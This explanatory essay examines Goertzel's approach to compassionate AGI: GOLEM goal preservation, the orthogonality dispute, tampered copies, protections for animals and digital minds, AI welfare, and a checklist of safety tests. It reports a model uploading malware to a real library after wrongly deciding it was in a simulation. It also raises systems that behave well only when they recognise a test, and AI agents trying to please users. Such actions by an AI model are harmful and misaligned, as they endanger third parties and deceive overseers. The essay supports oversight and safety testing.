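Goertzel thinks creating a compassionate AGI is no harder than other major engineering projects, and that the real difficulty is diverting money from profit and national security. Shapira replied that a child's compassion is partly inborn, so good parenting doesn't show that anyone can create compassion from nothing. Goertzel agreed that the capacity has to be there first, which is why his approach begins with architecture. But that capacity evolved in humans over millions of years, and his engineers would have to design it.

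There is little evidence yet that the recipe works. When Goertzel spoke to Shapira, he had not yet given his experimental agent, OmegaClaw, the goal system he had designed. He planned to begin testing the two together in autumn 2026. The agent sometimes tried to please its users and completely misunderstood what they wanted.

More advanced models have the same problem. The Harvard Gazette describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real software library. This arguably broke one of the absolute rules in its constitution. A compassionate AGI could do something similar if it believed its victims weren't real.

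### Whether good goals last

An AGI that can rewrite itself might lose its original goals by accident. Goertzel's design for preventing this is called GOLEM. Before the system replaces its current program, it goes through these steps:

1. One component searches for possible new programs.
2. Another predicts what the world would be like if the system ran each of them.
3. A third scores each predicted world by how well it meets the system's goals.
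4. A controlling program picks the one most likely to achieve them.

If p(w | P) is the probability that program P leads to world w, and u(w) is that world's score, the value of the program is roughly

V(P) = Σ p(w | P) u(w).

The system judges every change by the goals it has now. Suppose a compassionate AGI considers an upgrade that would make it twice as fast but indifferent to suffering. It predicts that its faster successor would let people suffer, rates that outcome poorly and rejects the upgrade. Goertzel expects a highly capable AGI to keep its goals because it would have a reason to protect them and enough foresight to do so.

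The weak point is the prediction. Suppose the first upgrade has a 1% chance of damaging the goals unnoticed, and each upgrade improves the system's foresight enough to halve that chance for the next. The total risk, however many upgrades follow, is at most

1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%,

and half of it comes from the first upgrade. But if the risk stayed at 1%, the chance that the goals would survive 100 upgrades would be only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

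Goertzel accepts that the early upgrades are the problem, because his mathematical argument for stable goals doesn't cover a system that has only just reached human level. He told Shapira that such a system lacks the computing power to simulate itself and its surroundings properly. Researchers also have no mathematical description of the human world good enough to prove what a change would do to it. He advises having the AGI reason as carefully as it can about each change and try it on a copy first, as OmegaClaw does. That would catch an upgrade that stops the system from working, but perhaps not one that makes it slightly less kind.

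GOLEM has two versions. In the fixed version, the parts that evaluate success can never change, which makes safety easier to prove, while in the adaptive version everything can change with experience. Goertzel sees ethical advantages in the adaptive version, because it seems odd to bind an advanced mind forever to rules that a much simpler one wrote.

In Goertzel's theory, a reflective mind is willing to revise its deepest beliefs, but his GOLEM architecture is designed to preserve its original goals. If the founders overlook some group of beings, a system with fixed goals will overlook them permanently. A system that can change its goals could correct the mistake, but its goals could also get worse. A possible compromise is to fix a few basic protections and require human approval for any other changes the AGI proposes.

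### The orthogonality dispute

Goal preservation matters less if very intelligent systems become kind anyway. According to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, they need not, because almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence could devote itself to curing disease or to covering the planet with paper clips.

Goertzel called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". He thinks a mind's goals develop together with everything else the mind does, so engineers can't swap them as separate parts. He cares about which combinations of goals and other traits are likely in practice. A mind picked at random might not care about humans, but developers don't pick minds at random.

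Shapira answered by separating three claims:

1. A highly intelligent system with terrible goals is possible.
2. Such systems make up a large share of all possible intelligent systems.
3. People will actually build one.

Goertzel thought the first was probably true and wasn't sure about the second. Both men agreed the third is the one to care about.

So they disagree less about the thesis than about how hard it is to build the right system. The thesis does not establish how likely a bad outcome is, and Goertzel is right to object when people use it as if it did. But it is enough to refute the idea that any superintelligence will be good, and Goertzel has no proof that a nasty AGI would become kinder. His plan therefore depends on developers choosing good goals at the start and on nobody replacing those goals later.

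### Copies with different goals

GOLEM protects an AGI's goals from the AGI's own mistakes, but not from a person who edits them. Someone with a complete copy could change the component that scores possible worlds so that it rewarded conquest instead of compassion. The rest of the design would then work just as well for the new goal, so the altered AGI would reject any upgrade that made it kinder.

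If Goertzel is right that goals are interwoven with the rest of a mind, a crude edit to an AGI's goals might make it work badly. But a thief could also use the published design to raise a new AGI on different values. Goertzel told Shapira that parents could bring up a child "like an attack dog", and the same would be true of an open AGI.

A network has a few partial defences against altered copies, though none would stop a government with its own data centres. It could refuse to share its machines, data and memories with copies that fail an inspection, which would leave an altered copy without much of the original's experience. It could divide the model so that nobody holds all of it, although users would then lose the freedom to run it themselves. It could also rely on the unaltered copies to outnumber the altered ones.

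Even if nobody tampers with the original, a network that has to struggle for chips and customers may be a bad place to develop a compassionate AGI, because Goertzel may be right that such struggles lead to evil.

### Beings without a vote

Suppose a network has a million members with one vote each. Its AGI proposes a new kind of chicken farm that would save every member $200 a year by keeping the birds in smaller cages. Nobody buys votes or lies about the proposal, and everyone votes yes. The proposal would pass under any of the voting rules that existing networks use, and under the scoring method that protected minorities in *Collective Constitutional AI*, even though the chickens would be worse off for their whole lives.

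Decentralisation protects the members who share control of an AGI from one another, but it gives no voice to those who can't take part, which could include digital minds. Suppose the AGI can run thousands of copies of itself, and the copies can suffer. The members vote to make them work without rest because this makes everyone's service cheaper. Sharing the decision among more people would change nothing if all of them gained from it.

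Voters sometimes act unselfishly. In 2018, about 63% of California's voters approved a law that gave hens, pigs and calves more space, although it was likely to raise food prices. But the animals' protection depended entirely on the voters' sympathy, and people may feel less sympathy for a computer program than for a calf.

Even careful schemes for public participation tend to leave out nonhuman sentient beings. Two of the principles that the American participants supported require the model to act as an assistant "to all human beings" and to avoid injuring "a human being". Neither gives the model a reason to object to the chicken farm. Beltoft and colleagues say that rules are legitimate only if everyone affected could agree to them in free discussion, which a chicken can't join. Under their labels, the smaller cages would count as settled unless people objected on the birds' behalf.

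### Three remedies

One remedy is to appoint guardians. In 2017 New Zealand recognised the Whanganui River as a legal person with two human representatives, one chosen by the government and one by Māori tribes. A network could give guardians for animals and digital minds the power to delay or veto certain decisions. Giving them only votes would do little in the chicken example, where a million members would outvote a handful of guardians. The hard question is who appoints the guardians, because members who want cheap chicken could choose ones who never object.

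AI agents might act as proxies instead. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this for humans in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. An agent interviewed each person and then spoke for them in a discussion about how to divide an AI safety budget. The 746 participants preferred this to giving their views to a single AI that decided alone, though most would rather have taken part themselves. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly.

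A proxy's influence depended on more than the strength of its case. In nearly 6,000 simulated discussions, agents had more influence when they were instructed to write longer messages or co-operate less. Agents that spoke later also had more influence, and some companies' models were more influential than others. A proxy for chickens would be only as good as its designers' understanding of chickens, because chickens, unlike people, can't be interviewed or complain that an agent has misrepresented them.

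A second remedy is to fix some protections in advance, such as a ban on causing severe suffering to any being that is probably sentient. Beltoft and colleagues would treat human rights this way, and a project could do the same for other beings. A fixed rule doesn't change when voters' opinions do, but it can become outdated. When Britain passed a law on animal sentience in 2022, it included octopuses and crabs because a scientific review had found strong evidence that they can feel. A rule written 20 years earlier would probably have protected only animals with backbones. The ban would also protect no one if whoever upgrades the software could quietly delete it.

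The third is to give the AGI goals that weigh the interests of all sentient beings. For each being i, let pᵢ be the probability that it is sentient, wᵢ the weight of its experiences compared with a human's, and bᵢ the benefit or harm it receives. The AGI would look for actions that make

Σ pᵢ wᵢ bᵢ

as large as possible. Suppose an action gives a million people one unit of benefit each and costs ten million chickens two units each. If chickens have an 80% chance of being sentient and a weight of 0.1, the harm comes to 1.6 million units and the AGI refuses. With a weight of 0.05, the harm is 0.8 million and it goes ahead.

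Nobody knows how to measure these weights, so whoever sets them has great power. The formula is also easy to exploit, because anyone with enough servers could create a billion copies of a program with a 1% chance of being sentient. If a sentient copy counted as much as a person, the billion copies would together count as much as ten million people.

The remedies work best together. Fixed protections can rule out the worst treatment while the weights remain uncertain, guardians can object when a protection is out of date, and broader goals can help the AGI detect harms that nobody reported. All three can still fail if humans are wrong about which beings are sentient.

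### How current models treat animals

Language models learn from human writing, so they tend to pick up common attitudes to animals. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave models about 1,000 statements that included prejudice against animals. The models usually recognised the prejudice but rarely condemned it. When they wrote freely, they often defended harm to farmed animals but refused to defend similar harm to other animals.

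*What do Large Language Models Say About Animals?* (Kanepajs, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 2,500 questions, made by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 ethical situations, and on others taken from Reddit. Models differed clearly in how likely their answers were to encourage harm. This suggests that developers' choices matter and that a project could improve its model by testing it. The study measured what models write, though, and an agent that runs a farm might act differently.

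If most people accept how farmed animals are treated, having more people write an AGI's rules will probably build that acceptance into the AGI. A small group of founders who cared about animals might write rules that protect them better than a fair vote would, though another small group could equally write worse ones.

### Possible AI welfare

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or have enough agency to matter morally. It doesn't claim that any current system meets either condition. It recommends that companies acknowledge the issue, assess their systems for evidence of consciousness and agency, and prepare policies for treating them with appropriate concern. Assessment is difficult partly because a model trained on human writing can describe pain convincingly whether or not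 it feels anything, so its own reports are weak evidence.

Companies disagree about how to treat the possible welfare of AI models. In 2025 Anthropic let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations, partly as a precaution in case the models have welfare. In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it is "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status. Microsoft's code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, rejects AI welfare and legal personhood, according to Harvard Gazette. The code also tells models to let users turn them off.

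By listing Claude models among its constitution's authors, Anthropic took a small step towards consulting the beings that the rules might affect. It is hard to tell how much this means, because Anthropic trained those models and could have shaped their opinions.

A consistent policy on how to treat AGIs would be harder to enforce in a decentralised network. A company can give all its models the same protection with one update, but if thousands of people run their own copies, each decides how to treat them, and some will be cruel or careless. Strong protections could also conflict with safety. If switching off an AGI might harm it, some members will hesitate to do so in an emergency. A project can reduce this conflict by saving a copy of a system before switching it off, so that the shutdown need not be permanent.

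### A checklist

General promises to benefit everyone are hard to check. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, Glenn proposes initial conditions for AGI that auditors could measure, including continuous inspection, a log of changes to the system and an off-switch that the system can't disable. He suggests that a failed inspection might alert Interpol, which could then shut the system down. A decentralised project would probably prefer to divide the power to shut it down among several independent groups.

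The conditions below cover all three claims. A project should meet them before its system reaches human level, because Goertzel has least assurance at that point that the system's goals will last. Passing these tests would not prove that an AGI is safe, since a capable system might behave well only when it recognises a test, but failing any would be a good reason to stop.

| Condition | Observable test |
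|---|---|
| The public has real power over goals | Participants adopt a rule that the organisers oppose, and outsiders confirm that the next version follows it |
| Minorities can challenge the rules | The project publishes dissenting versions and shows that no group loses in every revision |
| The system acts on its goals | Outside testers give it unfamiliar tasks, including some that it believes are simulated, and publish how often it breaks its rules |
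| Its goals survive upgrades | Testers compare sealed copies before and after many upgrades, using moral choices that the system has not seen |
| Altered copies get no help | Testers submit a copy with harmful goals, and the network refuses it machines, data and memories |
| Beings without a vote have independent guardians | Guardians whom the voters did not choose block a harmful proposal that most voters support |
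| Basic protections are hard to remove | In a trial, neither a majority of voters nor the people who upgrade the software can delete one alone |
| The system considers all sentient beings | Asked only to make a farm cheaper, it identifies harm to the animals and offers a less harmful plan |
| The project takes AI welfare seriously | Independent researchers assess each major version, and the project publishes its response |
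| People can stop the system | In an unannounced drill, several groups each manage to halt every copy on the network within a fixed time |
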